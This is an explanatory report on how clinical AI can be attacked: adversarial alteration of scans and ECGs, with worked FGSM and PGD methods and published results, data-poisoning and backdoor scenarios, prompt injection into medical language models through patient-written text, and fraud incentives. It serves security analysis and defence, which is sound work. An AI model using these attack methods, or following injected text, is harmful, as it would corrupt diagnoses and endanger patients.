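# Attacks on clinical AI and what they show about security assurance

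## Clinical AI, the ways it can be attacked, and what assurance means

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to diagnose, triage, document, advise or prescribe in patient care. Such software makes mistakes by accident, and people can also cause mistakes deliberately. Researchers have made diagnostic models misread scans by slightly altering the images, planted hidden faults in models by corrupting their training data, and steered medical language models by placing text in material the models read. Most of these demonstrations took place in laboratories or simulations. It is harder to determine whether the same attacks would work in a hospital and what evidence would justify calling a clinical system secure.

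Several kinds of clinical AI are in use in late 2026. Imaging software marks findings on scans or moves urgent scans up the queue. Risk scores use a patient's record to estimate, for example, how likely the patient is to deteriorate on a ward. AI scribes turn a recorded consultation into a draft note, and chatbots answer medical questions from patients and doctors. Agents take actions, such as renewing prescriptions in one US pilot.

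Imaging software has the best public count of any clinical AI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists AI-enabled medical devices authorised for sale in the United States on its page *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the list in September 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230 of them, or 76%, and cardiology, the next largest field, had 154. According to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), the FDA authorised 42 such devices in the two decades to 2015 and 335 in 2025.

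The FDA compiles the list by searching its public summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that the result is not comprehensive. Authorisation is only permission to sell, so a listed device may not be used in any hospital. Mesko found no authorised device that uses generative AI or a large language model, so the count excludes the scribes and chatbots that run on language models and are already in use. One candidate for authorisation is First Read, an Aidoc product that drafts report text from chest X-rays. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), it received a designation that brings priority review but not permission to sell.

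### One chest X-ray, from order to bill

Following a single scan is the easiest way to see where an attacker could interfere. *Securing Picture Archiving and Communication System (PACS)* (Cawthra, Hodges and colleagues, 2020), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, sets out the usual sequence. A clerk registers the patient. A clinician orders a chest X-ray and gives a reason for it, and the radiology information system (RIS), the department's scheduling and reporting software, assigns a slot. At this stage the clerk, the clinician and the hospital's IT staff can all change the order's contents. The patient has no account on these systems and is not on the guide's list of actors, but the patient's own words may well end up in the reason for the examination.

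A radiographer then takes the image, and the scanner saves it as a DICOM file. DICOM is the standard both for storing medical images and for sending them. *Is That Really My X-Ray?* (Yaben, Elzer and colleagues, 2026) explains that, alongside the pixels, the file holds the patient's name and date of birth, the referring doctor, clinical notes, and the machine's serial number. The radiographer checks the image, perhaps annotates it, and sends it to the PACS, the picture archiving and communication system that stores a hospital's scans. More people have access to the scans there, including technicians who maintain the equipment, software vendors who log in remotely to provide support, and specialists outside the hospital who may read them. DICOM does little to keep others out, because the standard makes authentication optional and many products ship with it switched off.

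The scan then goes to the AI model. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, draft guidance for British departments, describes a separately hosted AI platform that copies the image from the PACS and runs one or more models on it. The platform returns the marked-up image to the PACS and the findings as text to the RIS, then deletes its copy. The company that runs the platform now has access to the scan, and so does the maker of any model on it who supplies an update. Under the draft, the examination reaches the radiologist's worklist only after the AI analysis is complete, and the findings can determine its position in the list. Microsoft's *Workflow Integrations*, a help page for its radiology software, describes the same reordering when AI detects a critical finding. A false result can therefore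 do harm before any doctor sees the image, for example if the model misses a collapsed lung and the scan may then wait behind a dozen routine ones.

The radiologist reads the image alongside the patient's symptoms, earlier scans and blood tests, signs the report, and is legally responsible whether or not AI was used. This reading is the main human check on the model, but it isn't independent if the AI's answer is already on the screen. The College's draft warns of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, and recommends that trainees be able to turn off the AI's marks for a first reading. Sometimes the AI has also drafted a report. AuntMinnie's *Integrated AI-PACS lightens chest imaging load* describes a trial in which Datta and colleagues ran a combined system on 700 X-rays and 300 CT scans. The software automatically chose a model for each case, then saved to the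 patient's folder the marked-up images and a report written by a language model.

The signed report goes into the patient's electronic record, where other doctors act on it, and billing staff use it to file an insurance claim. Someone could profit from a false finding at this step, so fraud is one plausible motive for an attack. Hospitals and researchers may also copy stored images and reports into datasets for training new models, and whoever collects, labels or hosts those datasets can alter them.

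### Three points of attack

An attacker can interfere with the input, the training data or the text that a language model reads.

To attack the input, the attacker changes the image somewhere between the scanner and the model. An input altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output is called an adversarial example. The change may be far smaller than one needed to deceive a person, because the attacker exploits the model's arithmetic and does not have to add a convincing tumour. The attacker does need access to the file or the equipment that produces it.

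An attacker can also act earlier, by corrupting the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. This is called data poisoning. One version leaves a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a signal chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model performs normally and passes its tests. The attacker does not need access to the hospital where the harm occurs, and one poisoned model may go to many hospitals.

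Attacks through text are possible only where a language model is in use. Such a model receives its instructions and the material it processes as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them. Prompt injection means placing text in that material so that the model treats it as an instruction. In its draft, the College expects language models to work with referral, scheduling and reporting information in the RIS, and anyone whose words reach those fields may then have a way in. That could include the patient, whom Cawthra and colleagues could reasonably leave out in 2020. In principle, prompt injection needs the least access of any of these attacks, since writing in the right place may be enough.

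Security engineers also sort attacks by what they damage. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information can see it, integrity means that nobody has changed it without authority, and availability means that systems work when people need them. The 2024 ransomware attacks on the US companies Ascension Health and Change Healthcare damaged availability. Yaben and colleagues recall that hospitals cancelled procedures, diverted ambulances and went back to paper charts. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) studies membership inference, an attack on confidentiality. The attacker uses a model's confidence in its answer to work out whether a given patient's data helped to train it, which can itself reveal a diagnosis. Across seven clinical datasets, the attack succeeded almost perfectly against some patients, even where its average success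 over all records was close to guessing.

Integrity is the main concern with clinical AI because a corrupted answer can look exactly like a sound one. Staff will notice a locked computer more readily than a false "no abnormality" result. Cawthra and colleagues rated the risk of misdiagnosis from an altered image as high without protective measures, and noted that clinicians may not detect the alteration. Their rating is a judgement about a laboratory network built to resemble a hospital's, not a count of incidents.

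### What an attacker knows and can reach

Whether any of this endangers a particular hospital depends on the assumed attacker. A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. Yaben and colleagues give an unusually clear one. Their attacker has no stolen password, no special knowledge of any vendor's product and no foothold inside the hospital. The attacker can do only what the researchers' scanning program did, which was to find image servers over the internet, connect to them and send a harmless test command. The attacker may want to steal images, insert or replace records, or shut the service down.

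In January 2026 the researchers scanned the internet for DICOM systems, discarded 2,625 addresses that looked like decoys or faulty responders, and were left with 4,021. Of these, 42 refused the connection, and the other 3,979 accepted it without encryption or any check on who was connecting. DICOM has a command for storing a file on a server, and an outsider could use it to plant a false scan on a system with no access control. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not try this or open any patient's record. They presumed that a server that accepts a test command from a stranger will also accept other commands. This is reasonable but untested, and an open archive does not necessarily supply scans to an AI model.

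A threat model specifies both the attacker's reach and the attacker's knowledge, and most of the laboratory work depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters (the numbers fixed by training), and can use them to calculate which small change to an image will push the output furthest in the wrong direction. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and can typically only submit inputs and see the outputs. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a user who submits a chest X-ray and receives an estimate of a 78% chance of pneumonia.

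White-box attacks are stronger but require the model's parameters, which a careful vendor will not release. They can still happen in practice because some medical models are public, including the two chest X-ray models that Knolle and colleagues used to test a realistic attack. An attacker can also build an attack on a public model and try it on a private one. Researchers call it transfer when this works, and only experiments can show how often it does.

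### Why an accurate model may still be insecure

A model's maker validates it by running it on cases with known answers and reporting how often it was right. The usual figures are sensitivity, the share of sick patients that the model flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it clears. The College's draft asks for both with every AI result. They are useful measures of how the model performs on patients like those in the test.

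If a model gets all 3,000 randomly chosen cases right, a standard statistical rule gives 95% confidence that its error rate on similar cases is below about 0.1%. This inference depends on the cases being chosen at random. An attacker instead searches for a case the model gets wrong, and can exploit any within reach, however rare it is among ordinary patients.

The difference can be put in symbols. Let *f* be the model, *x* an image, *y* the correct diagnosis and *δ* the change an attacker makes. Validation estimates

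P[ *f*(*x*) ≠ *y* ],

the chance of an error on a patient drawn at random. For an attack on the image, security depends on

P[ *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y* for some *δ* with no value larger than *ε* ],

where *ε* is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make to any input value. The first quantity can be close to 0 while the second is close to 1. Nothing in a validation study would reveal it, because nobody in the study was looking for *δ*. For text the position is worse, since the attacker may write any sentence at all and no tester can try them all.

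Even ordinary validation is limited for many authorised devices. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reported that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials and found three evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission. Makers bring most devices to market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to a product already on sale, though the FDA also asks for cybersecurity evidence. The MIT team would like trials of at least 2,000 patients after clearance. These would show much better whether the devices help people, but would provide almost no evidence about security unless somebody attacked the device during the trial.

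Monitoring after installation can also miss attacks. The College's draft tells departments to watch for unexpected performance and names software failure, drift and version changes as causes. These tend to shift results across many patients, whereas an attacker who wants one false result for one patient will barely change the average.

Security assurance is confidence, justified by evidence, that a system resists a stated threat model. The threat model is the most important part of this definition because it makes the claim specific enough to test. Testers could try to refute the claim that "an outsider who can submit images but cannot see the parameters will not be able to hide a collapsed lung," whereas "this model is secure" is too vague to check. Engineers sometimes present such a specific claim and its support as a structured argument called an assurance case.

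Evidence about attacks on clinical AI comes from very different sources. Threat analysts work out who would gain from an attack and what access they would need, and the strength of their conclusions depends on whether they draw on incidents or on judgement. Laboratory attacks on images and training data are a guide to real threats only if an attacker could get as much knowledge and access as the experimenters gave themselves. Simulated prompt attacks on medical language models are more informative if the researchers tested a product as patients use it, rather than a bare model without its filters. Tests with human readers help show whether a doctor would catch a model's mistakes. Observation of deployed systems could show whether attacks happen in practice, but a lack of reports is weak evidence unless someone was in a position to notice an attack. A trial of a defence is convincing only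 if it included adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of that defence. The assurance that regulation provides depends on whether makers must show that their systems withstand attack, or only that they have considered it.

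## Who would attack clinical AI, and why: the evidence from threat analysis

A threat model begins with what the attacker wants, and in US medicine the most obvious motive is money. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2019, first released in 2018), Finlayson, Chung and colleagues built three diagnostic image models, fooled them, and then asked who would do this in practice. They concluded that medicine is unusually exposed. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues made the same argument to a wider readership in *Science* in March 2019.

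US hospitals and doctors bill insurers for each visit using standard codes, which determine the payment. Providers earn more by using higher-paying codes, so insurers have a financial reason to reject those codes. The United States spent about $3.3 trillion on health care in 2016, and one estimate cited in the 2018 paper put the cost of medical fraud at up to $272 billion in 2011. Insurers already require certain tests as proof of a diagnosis. Finlayson and colleagues expected them to start requiring an algorithm's confirmation too, and anyone who could secretly manipulate that algorithm could then redirect payments.

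Attackers stand to gain more from each attack on a drug trial. The paper cites a median revenue of up to $1.67 billion for a cancer drug four years after approval. If regulators let an algorithm measure whether tumours shrank, a company would have a strong reason to influence the measurement.

Finlayson and colleagues also argued that something close to an attack is already routine. Upcoding means billing for a more expensive service than the one provided, and some versions involve no false statement. In *Science*, they describe advice on the Endocrine Society's website not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers tend to reject that combination. The website advised doctors to bill instead for the conditions that make up the syndrome, such as high blood pressure. In symbols, the biller looks for a change of codes *δ* to the original claim *x* that turns the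 output of the insurer's software *f* from "deny" to "pay".

Upcoding resembles an adversarial attack only to a limited extent. An adversarial image exploits an error in a model, whereas a well-chosen billing code often exploits a payment rule that is working as written. Upcoding is good evidence that providers will tailor what they submit to the system used to assess it, but no evidence that they have the skill or the need to calculate changes to pixels.

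### The technical conditions

Finlayson and colleagues also gave several reasons why medical models might be easier to attack than others. The first is that the correct answer is often unclear. Specialists disagree about borderline scans, so if an attacker alters only those, a human reviewer has little basis for objecting. Doctors would also most like a model's help with borderline cases.

Medical images are also highly standardised, so an attack has to work under fewer conditions. An altered road sign has to fool a car's camera from many angles and in changing light, while a chest X-ray has a set position and exposure. But the authors thought standardisation might also make defences designed for medical images easier to build.

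Shared designs could make transfer easier. Developers built most successful published models by taking one of a few networks trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, and adjusting it for a medical task.

Their last main condition is slow updating. In 2013 most US hospitals still used a dictionary of diagnosis codes published in 1978, although a revision had been available since 1990. They inferred from this that known weaknesses would persist for years. The argument is weaker today where an outside platform runs the models, as in the Royal College of Radiologists' draft, because the maker can replace a model without rebuilding the hospital's software.

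### A dermatologist, a trial sponsor and an insurer

The paper's best-developed scenario concerns skin surgery. US dermatologists usually earn a fee per procedure, and the paper cites one in Florida who was sentenced to 22 years in prison after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. In the scenario, an insurer responds by paying for the removal of a mole only if a model classifies the photograph as melanoma. A dishonest dermatologist could first submit photographs of other patients' melanomas. If the insurer then checked that each photograph belonged to the right patient, the dermatologist could imperceptibly alter the patient's own photograph instead.

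Skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often nearly as distinctive as fingerprints, so an insurer can compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones or search for the same image in other claims. Neither check catches an adversarial alteration, because it leaves the identifying features in place.

In the trial scenario, a company alters the scans taken after treatment so that the model measures the tumours as smaller than they are. The company could even publish the scans, since nobody would see the change. But altering scans does not affect how long patients live, so a trial that also counted deaths would limit what the company could gain.

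In the third scenario, the attacker is an insurer that must pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirms diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina. The insurer could add noise to mildly positive images to reduce the number of operations. To do this, it would need access to the images before the model analyzed them, so the suggested safeguard is to have a third party run the analysis. An eye doctor who wanted more operations could instead fix a specially designed patch to the camera lens, which would make every patient appear ill without the doctor altering any image files.

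### When altering the image would pay

All three scenarios assume that simpler fraud has stopped working. A small calculation shows why this matters. Its figures are invented for illustration. Let *G* be the payment for a claim, *p* the chance that the insurer pays, *d* the chance that it catches the fraud, and *L* the loss to the fraudster if it does. Then

expected gain per claim = *pG* − *dL*.

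This example assumes that *G* is $1,000 and *L* is $20,000, and that if the insurer checks only codes, any false claim has a 95% chance of payment and a 1% chance of detection. The expected gain is $950 − $200 = $750, and altering an image does not increase it.

Now the insurer adds a melanoma model. A false claim with the patient's genuine photograph has a 10% chance of payment and a 2% chance of detection. A swapped photograph does as well as a false code did before the model was added. An altered photograph has an 80% chance of payment and a 1% chance of detection. When the insurer then starts matching photographs to patients, a swapped photograph's chance of payment falls to 30% and its chance of detection rises to 20%.

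| What the insurer checks | False code, genuine photograph | Another patient's photograph | Altered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes only | $750 | $750 | $750 |
| Codes and the model's reading | −$300 | $750 | $600 |
| Codes, the model's reading and the patient's identity | −$300 | −$3,700 | $600 |

Preparing the altered photographs also has a fixed cost. If it is $30,000, the fraudster needs 50 claims averaging $600 each to break even, and would make a profit of $270,000 after 500. Cheaper attack software would lower the break-even point, but in the first two rows the attack would still be no better than simpler fraud. The attack also stops being profitable once the chance of detection passes 4%. A pathologist who examines the removed moles could raise the chance above 4% if nearly all of one surgeon's cases turned out to be benign.

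The incentive to attack a model depends on the other checks around it. A model becomes worth attacking when an insurer blocks the easier routes to fraud and relies on the model for the final decision.

### Fraud and coding in 2025 and 2026

Recent prosecutions suggest that easier routes to fraud are still open. According to the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *National Health Care Fraud Takedown Results in 455 Defendants Charged* (2026), federal and state prosecutors brought cases in June 2026 involving over $6.5 billion in allegedly false claims. The defendants included 90 doctors and other licensed professionals. One defendant allegedly billed Illinois for 500 or more hours of therapy a day, more than the staff could have delivered even working 24 hours a day.

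The equivalent operation in 2025 led to charges against 324 defendants over $14.6 billion in intended losses, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of Texas' *Four Individuals Charged in Northern District of Texas*. A single organisation accounted for more than $10 billion of that figure, so the lower total in 2026 does not show that fraud fell. In civil cases, the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* attributes over $5.7 billion of that record sum to health care. Many of these cases are allegations or settlements, and the totals include only fraud that was detected.

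One of the 2026 cases comes close to an attack on a detector. A Californian hospice owner allegedly enrolled patients who were not dying. Such patients tend to leave hospice alive, and the owner believed that investigators used software to look for a high rate of live discharges. Prosecutors allege that he paid a funeral home employee $1,000 to $3,000 per person for the details of people who had just died, then billed Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, for a few days of care for each. Adding false records of patients who died lowers the rate, so the owner needed to know only what the software measured. For example, if 40 of 50 patients leave alive, the rate is 80%, and adding 50 such records reduces it to 40%.

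Lawful medical billing has become a contest between automated systems. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky (2025), in *Policy brief*, report that AI scribes produce fuller notes, which support higher-paying codes. At Texas Oncology, recorded diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit with a scribe. In October 2025 the insurer Cigna began automatically cutting many claims for complex visits by one level unless the notes clearly justified them. An executive at the hospital chain Providence called the result "AI fighting AI" (Roy and S K, Reuters, March 2026).

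Insurers say hospitals are exploiting the new tools. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) analysed claims to Blue Cross Blue Shield insurers from 2022 to 2025. At hospitals where use of the code for anaemia after childbirth grew most, the share of maternity admissions with that code rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose only from 0.8% to 1.2%. One insurer audited maternity cases at a hospital system with extreme growth and found that fewer than 20% met the clinical criteria.

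The audit is the best evidence, but it covers one outlier. Flat transfusion rates prove less, since mild anaemia may not need a transfusion. The study also inferred the connection to AI from timing, without measuring which hospitals used it. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes the rise in complex coding to older and sicker patients and accuses insurers of cutting payments without reading the records. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports later Blue Cross research that put the cost of AI-assisted coding at $942 million through 2025. Makers of the billing tools blame the payment system instead, according to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026).

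Insurers have the same temptation when their own income depends on diagnoses. Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers more for members with more recorded illness. *Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (Chang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that intensive coding causes Medicare to overpay by about $40 billion a year. *The Game(ing) isn't Over* (Correa and Patil) gives an official advisory body's estimate of $22 billion for 2026. The industry disputes such figures. *MedPAC* (Buck, 2026), a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, cites a government analysis that found a coding gap of only 1.5–2%.

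This confirms that both sides stand to gain or lose a lot of money from each other's software, though so far more through codes and notes than through images. None of it is an adversarial attack in the laboratory sense, but if a vendor tunes a coding tool to maximise paid claims, the tuning could also uncover weaknesses in an insurer's model without anyone intending an attack.

### Attack or workaround?

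In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objected that the *Science* article had adopted the insurer's view of the problem. He distinguishes adversarial examples, which turn a model's right answer into a wrong one, from workarounds, which do the reverse. Workers who depend on automated decisions use workarounds all the time. Slee cites welfare caseworkers in Ontario who learned to enter clients' details in ways that brought the software's decisions closer to their own reading of need and the law.

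Fraud and good care can be distinguished mathematically only if somebody knows the right answer, which in medicine is often impossible for an individual case. In a hypothetical example from *Science*, a doctor is certain that a patient needs an opioid, but the insurer's risk model will reject it, so the doctor types phrases chosen to secure approval.

Slee is right about that case, and probably about the advice on metabolic syndrome. His objection doesn't apply to the hospice owner, whose records allegedly described care that never took place. Data from many patients can also provide evidence of misreporting even when the right diagnosis for any one of them is uncertain. If doctors are correcting a model's mistakes, the extra diagnoses should usually hold up in an audit, and the anaemia codes mostly did not. Chang and colleagues similarly check whether insurers that record more diagnoses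 also provide more of the relevant treatment. They warn that their ranking identifies which insurers to audit first and does not prove misreporting.

Slee also opposed a proposal by Finlayson and colleagues that hospitals store a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each image when it is captured, so that investigators could detect later changes. He feared this would reduce doctors to supervised data-entry clerks. The danger seems smaller than he suggests, because most workarounds involve choosing words and codes, which an image hash does not constrain. For the same reason, the safeguard would not affect most billing fraud.

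His complaint that insurers escape attention fits the *Science* article better than the 2018 paper, which describes an insurer suppressing diagnoses of eye disease. Security analysts should define an attack by the rule it breaks, such as a ban on false records or unauthorised changes to images. Otherwise an insurer can call any answer it dislikes an attack.

### Eight projected poisoning attacks

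Attackers can have motives other than money and targets other than billing. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi et al., 2026) uses published laboratory results on poisoning to construct eight health care scenarios, and gives each a confidence label. No scenario received "high", which would have meant direct support from studies relevant to health care. "Medium" means support from similar studies in other fields, and "low" means extrapolation with significant uncertainty.

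| Projected attack | Attacker | Estimated time to detection | Authors' confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray model misses pneumonia in chosen groups | Insider with PACS access | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Language model favours certain drugs | Insider who can submit feedback | 6–12 months | Medium |
| Operating-room scheduler favours certain providers | Insider with system access | 3–6 months | Medium |
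| Jointly trained pathology model misclassifies rare cancers | One compromised institution | Over 1 year | Medium |
| Fake patients plant false histories through AI scribes | Organised group | Over 1 year, or never | Low |
| Organ-matching model favours certain centres or groups | Insider at the allocation network | 3–5 years | Low |
| Crisis triage model gives chosen groups lower priority | Insider with past crisis records | Over 1 year | Low |
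| Vendor's base model carries a fault into 50–200 institutions | State, vendor insider or competitor | Over 1 year | Medium |

All eight are projections, and the detection times are expert estimates, as the paper plainly states. Yet it concludes that the question is "not if data poisoning will occur in clinical AI, but when". Five medium and three low ratings do not support that certainty.

Abtahi and colleagues' most original claim is that privacy law helps attackers, which they illustrate with a fake-patient scenario. An organiser recruits 200 to 500 people, at $100 to $400 each, to attend appointments over 12 to 18 months and recite scripted symptoms. AI scribes record the stories as told, and the health system later trains its models on them. Detecting the pattern requires comparing many patients' records. Abtahi and colleagues argue that the US health privacy law HIPAA and the European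 data protection law GDPR make hospitals reluctant to do this.

They concede that both laws permit such analysis for legitimate purposes, and describe the difficulty as "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". US investigators already analyse data across patients. In the Illinois therapy case, they found that patients were in hospital elsewhere on days when the defendant billed for treating them. The claim is plausible for hospitals, whose security teams lack the powers of government investigators, but it is too strong as a general statement about privacy law.

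Secrecy looks like a bigger obstacle to this plot than the paper suggests. Hundreds of paid recruits would have to stay quiet for more than a year. Where federal money is involved, US whistleblowers typically receive 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, and they filed a record 1,297 suits in the 2025 fiscal year. A lone insider is a much more credible attacker.

### Attackers by motive and access

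The possible attackers differ in how much is known about their motives. For some there are court cases, and for others only an analogy.

| Attacker | What they might want | What they can reach | Best evidence of motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Higher payments, or approval of care | Images, notes and codes before submission | Fraud prosecutions and disputes over coding |
| Payer | Fewer costly treatments, or higher risk scores | Claims software and members' diagnosis records | Medicare Advantage coding |
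| Trial sponsor | A successful trial | Scans and measurements from participants | The value of an approved drug |
| Insider | Personal gain, sabotage or harm to a chosen group | Training data and stored images | Projection by Abtahi and colleagues |
| Extortionist | A ransom | Systems open to the internet, or a stolen account | The 2024 ransomware attacks on US health companies |
| State | A hidden fault to use in a crisis | A vendor that supplies many hospitals | Analogy with SolarWinds, a software maker whose compromised product reached thousands of organisations |
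| Patient | A drug, a benefit or faster treatment | Their own words, in forms, chats and consultations | Prosecutions over illegally supplied opioids |

Extortionists already have a profitable method in locking computers, so they have little reason to falsify scans unless hospitals stop paying.

Threat analysis establishes convincingly that providers and payers have the motive and opportunity to attack clinical AI, but it cannot establish how often attacks occur. That would require a count of attacks and of the systems exposed to them. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2019 that sophisticated adversarial attacks had "yet to be found" in health care. The billions lost to ordinary fraud are not evidence that such attacks are common, and may even be a reason to expect fewer of them, because people who can still profit from a false billing code have little reason to attack a model.

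## Altering the image: laboratory attacks on diagnostic models

The dishonest dermatologist in the insurance scenario has to change a photograph so that a model classifies it differently without a person noticing the change. Computer scientists published ways to do this to everyday photographs in 2013 and 2014. Since 2018, medical researchers have tried them on eye photographs, X-rays, heart tracings and tissue slides, and have usually made the model fail.

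### How a gradient attack works

To train a model, developers give it an image, measure how wrong its answer is (the loss), and adjust its parameters to reduce the loss. They work out which way to adjust each parameter using the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the loss would rise or fall if each parameter went up slightly. In a gradient attack, the attacker keeps the parameters fixed, runs the same calculation on the image's pixels, and adjusts the pixels to increase the loss.

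The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. The attacker adds the full budget *ε* to every pixel value with a positive gradient and subtracts it from every value with a negative one. This would be the best possible attack if the loss changed in a straight line. In a real network it curves, and a change that helps the attacker at first may stop helping a little further on. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

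*x*ₜ₊₁ = clip[ *x*ₜ + *α* · sign( ∇ₓ *L*( *f*(*x*ₜ), *y* ) ) ]

Here *x*ₜ is the image after *t* steps, *f* is the model, *y* is the correct diagnosis, *L* is the loss, ∇ₓ*L* is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and *α* is the step size. If a step moves a pixel's value more than *ε* from the original, the clip operation returns it to that limit. For example, a pixel might start at 0.50, with *ε* = 0.02 and *α* = 0.01. If the gradient is positive for three steps in a row, the value rises to 0.51, then to 0.52, and stays there because clipping cancels the third step.

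Simple arithmetic explains why such small changes can matter. An image of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose a simplified model multiplies each value by a weight, positive or negative, with an average size of 0.001, and adds up the results. A total score of 2.94 corresponds to 95% confidence that the patient is ill. The attacker now moves every value by 0.02 in whichever direction lowers the score:

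150,528 × 0.001 × 0.02 ≈ 3.01

The score drops to about −0.07 and the confidence to about 48%, so the answer changes from "ill" to "healthy".

If the attacker instead chooses each direction at random, most of the changes cancel out. With weights of roughly equal size, the typical shift is √150,528 × 0.001 × 0.02, or about 0.008, and the confidence stays at 95%. The coordinated change has nearly 400 times the effect, although both alter every pixel by the same amount. The same accumulation of tiny changes is a large part of why attacks on diagnostic networks work, even though those networks are not linear.

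### Three classifiers and a patch

Finlayson and colleagues tested the idea on models for three medical tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy serious enough to refer in photographs of the retina, a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, and melanoma in magnified photographs of moles. For each task, they took a ResNet-50 network, a standard design, that had already been trained on ImageNet and adjusted it using public medical images. They ran PGD for 20 iterations with *ε* = 0.02.

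For the black-box version, they trained a separate model, built the attack on that model, and used the altered images against the original. They also tried an adversarial patch, a visible disc with a computed pattern that covers part of the image. PGD calculates a new change for each image, but an attacker makes a patch only once. The patch is optimised over many images, positions and rotations so that it works almost anywhere. As a control, the researchers pasted in patches cut from real images that the model had classified most confidently as the wrong answer.

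| Accuracy on | Eye | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| PGD, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PGD, black-box | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial patch, black-box | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.37% |
| Natural patch (control) | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

Under the white-box attack, the models misclassified every image, with an average confidence of 100%. A doctor who relied on the confidence figure to spot doubtful cases would have had no warning.

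The natural-patch control is less reassuring than its accuracy figures suggest. AUROC measures how well a classifier ranks sick patients above healthy ones. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is always reversed. Natural patches, which are pieces of another patient's image, cut the AUROC from 0.937 to 0.539 for chest images and from 0.858 to 0.482 for skin images, roughly the level of chance. Computed patches reversed the ranking almost completely, with AUROCs below 0.005 in every test.

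The black-box attacker in this experiment still knew a great deal about the target. The substitute model had the same ResNet-50 design, and both models were trained on the same public data. A real attacker might have to guess the design and would not have a company's private images. The researchers themselves judged the PGD changes to be invisible, and they added the patches to image files rather than taking photographs through an altered lens.

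### Heart tracings

When PGD alters an electrocardiogram (ECG), the trace of the heart's electrical activity, it leaves square steps that no heart produces. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, avoided these steps by averaging each point of the change with its neighbours and optimising the smoothed result. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2020.

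The researchers attacked a 13-layer network that had won a public contest in 2017 and was trained on short single-lead ECG recordings like those from a smartwatch. It sorted traces into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke), other rhythms and noise, with 88% accuracy. The white-box attack changed the diagnosis for 74% of the traces the network had classified correctly. For patients with atrial fibrillation, the researchers specifically aimed to make the network report a normal rhythm.

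Unlike Finlayson and colleagues, they checked their work with clinicians. Two specialists compared 250 original traces with their altered copies and judged, on average, that 246.5 of the pairs showed the same class of rhythm. In another test, the specialists correctly picked the altered trace from a pair 95% of the time with ordinary PGD but only 62% of the time with the smoothed attack, where guessing would give 50%. Two readers is a small sample, but their judgments are better evidence that the alterations are invisible than an author's own impression.

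Han and colleagues also took one altered trace, added small random changes, smoothed it again, and repeated this 1,000 times. The network misclassified all 1,000 resulting traces. A genuine trace can therefore have a whole range of altered versions that look the same to a cardiologist but that the network misclassifies, so correcting the model for only one of them would fix very little.

According to Medical Xpress (2020), the researchers conceded that a hacker would need direct access to a device's data, which is unlikely in practice. This is a fair reason to doubt that a stranger could attack somebody's watch, but it applies much less to a trial sponsor or clinic that already holds the recordings.

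### What makes an attack transfer

An attacker who has the image file but not the model depends on transfer. Early medical studies tested transfer under conditions that favored the attacker, with the substitute and target models trained on the same patients. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) varied those conditions one at a time. They trained two network designs, Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121, on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and lymph node slides, then attacked each model using a substitute that differed in design, training data or initial parameters. Some models were pre-trained on ImageNet, and others started with random parameters. The attacker could not query the target.

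| How the attacker's model compares with the target | Eye AUROC | Chest AUROC | Lymph node AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pre-trained, same design, same patients | 0.94 → 0.00 | 0.78 → 0.31 | 0.87 → 0.61 |
| Both pre-trained, different design, same patients | 0.94 → 0.24 | 0.78 → 0.50 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Both random start, same design, same patients | 0.86 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.48 | 0.87 → 0.41 |
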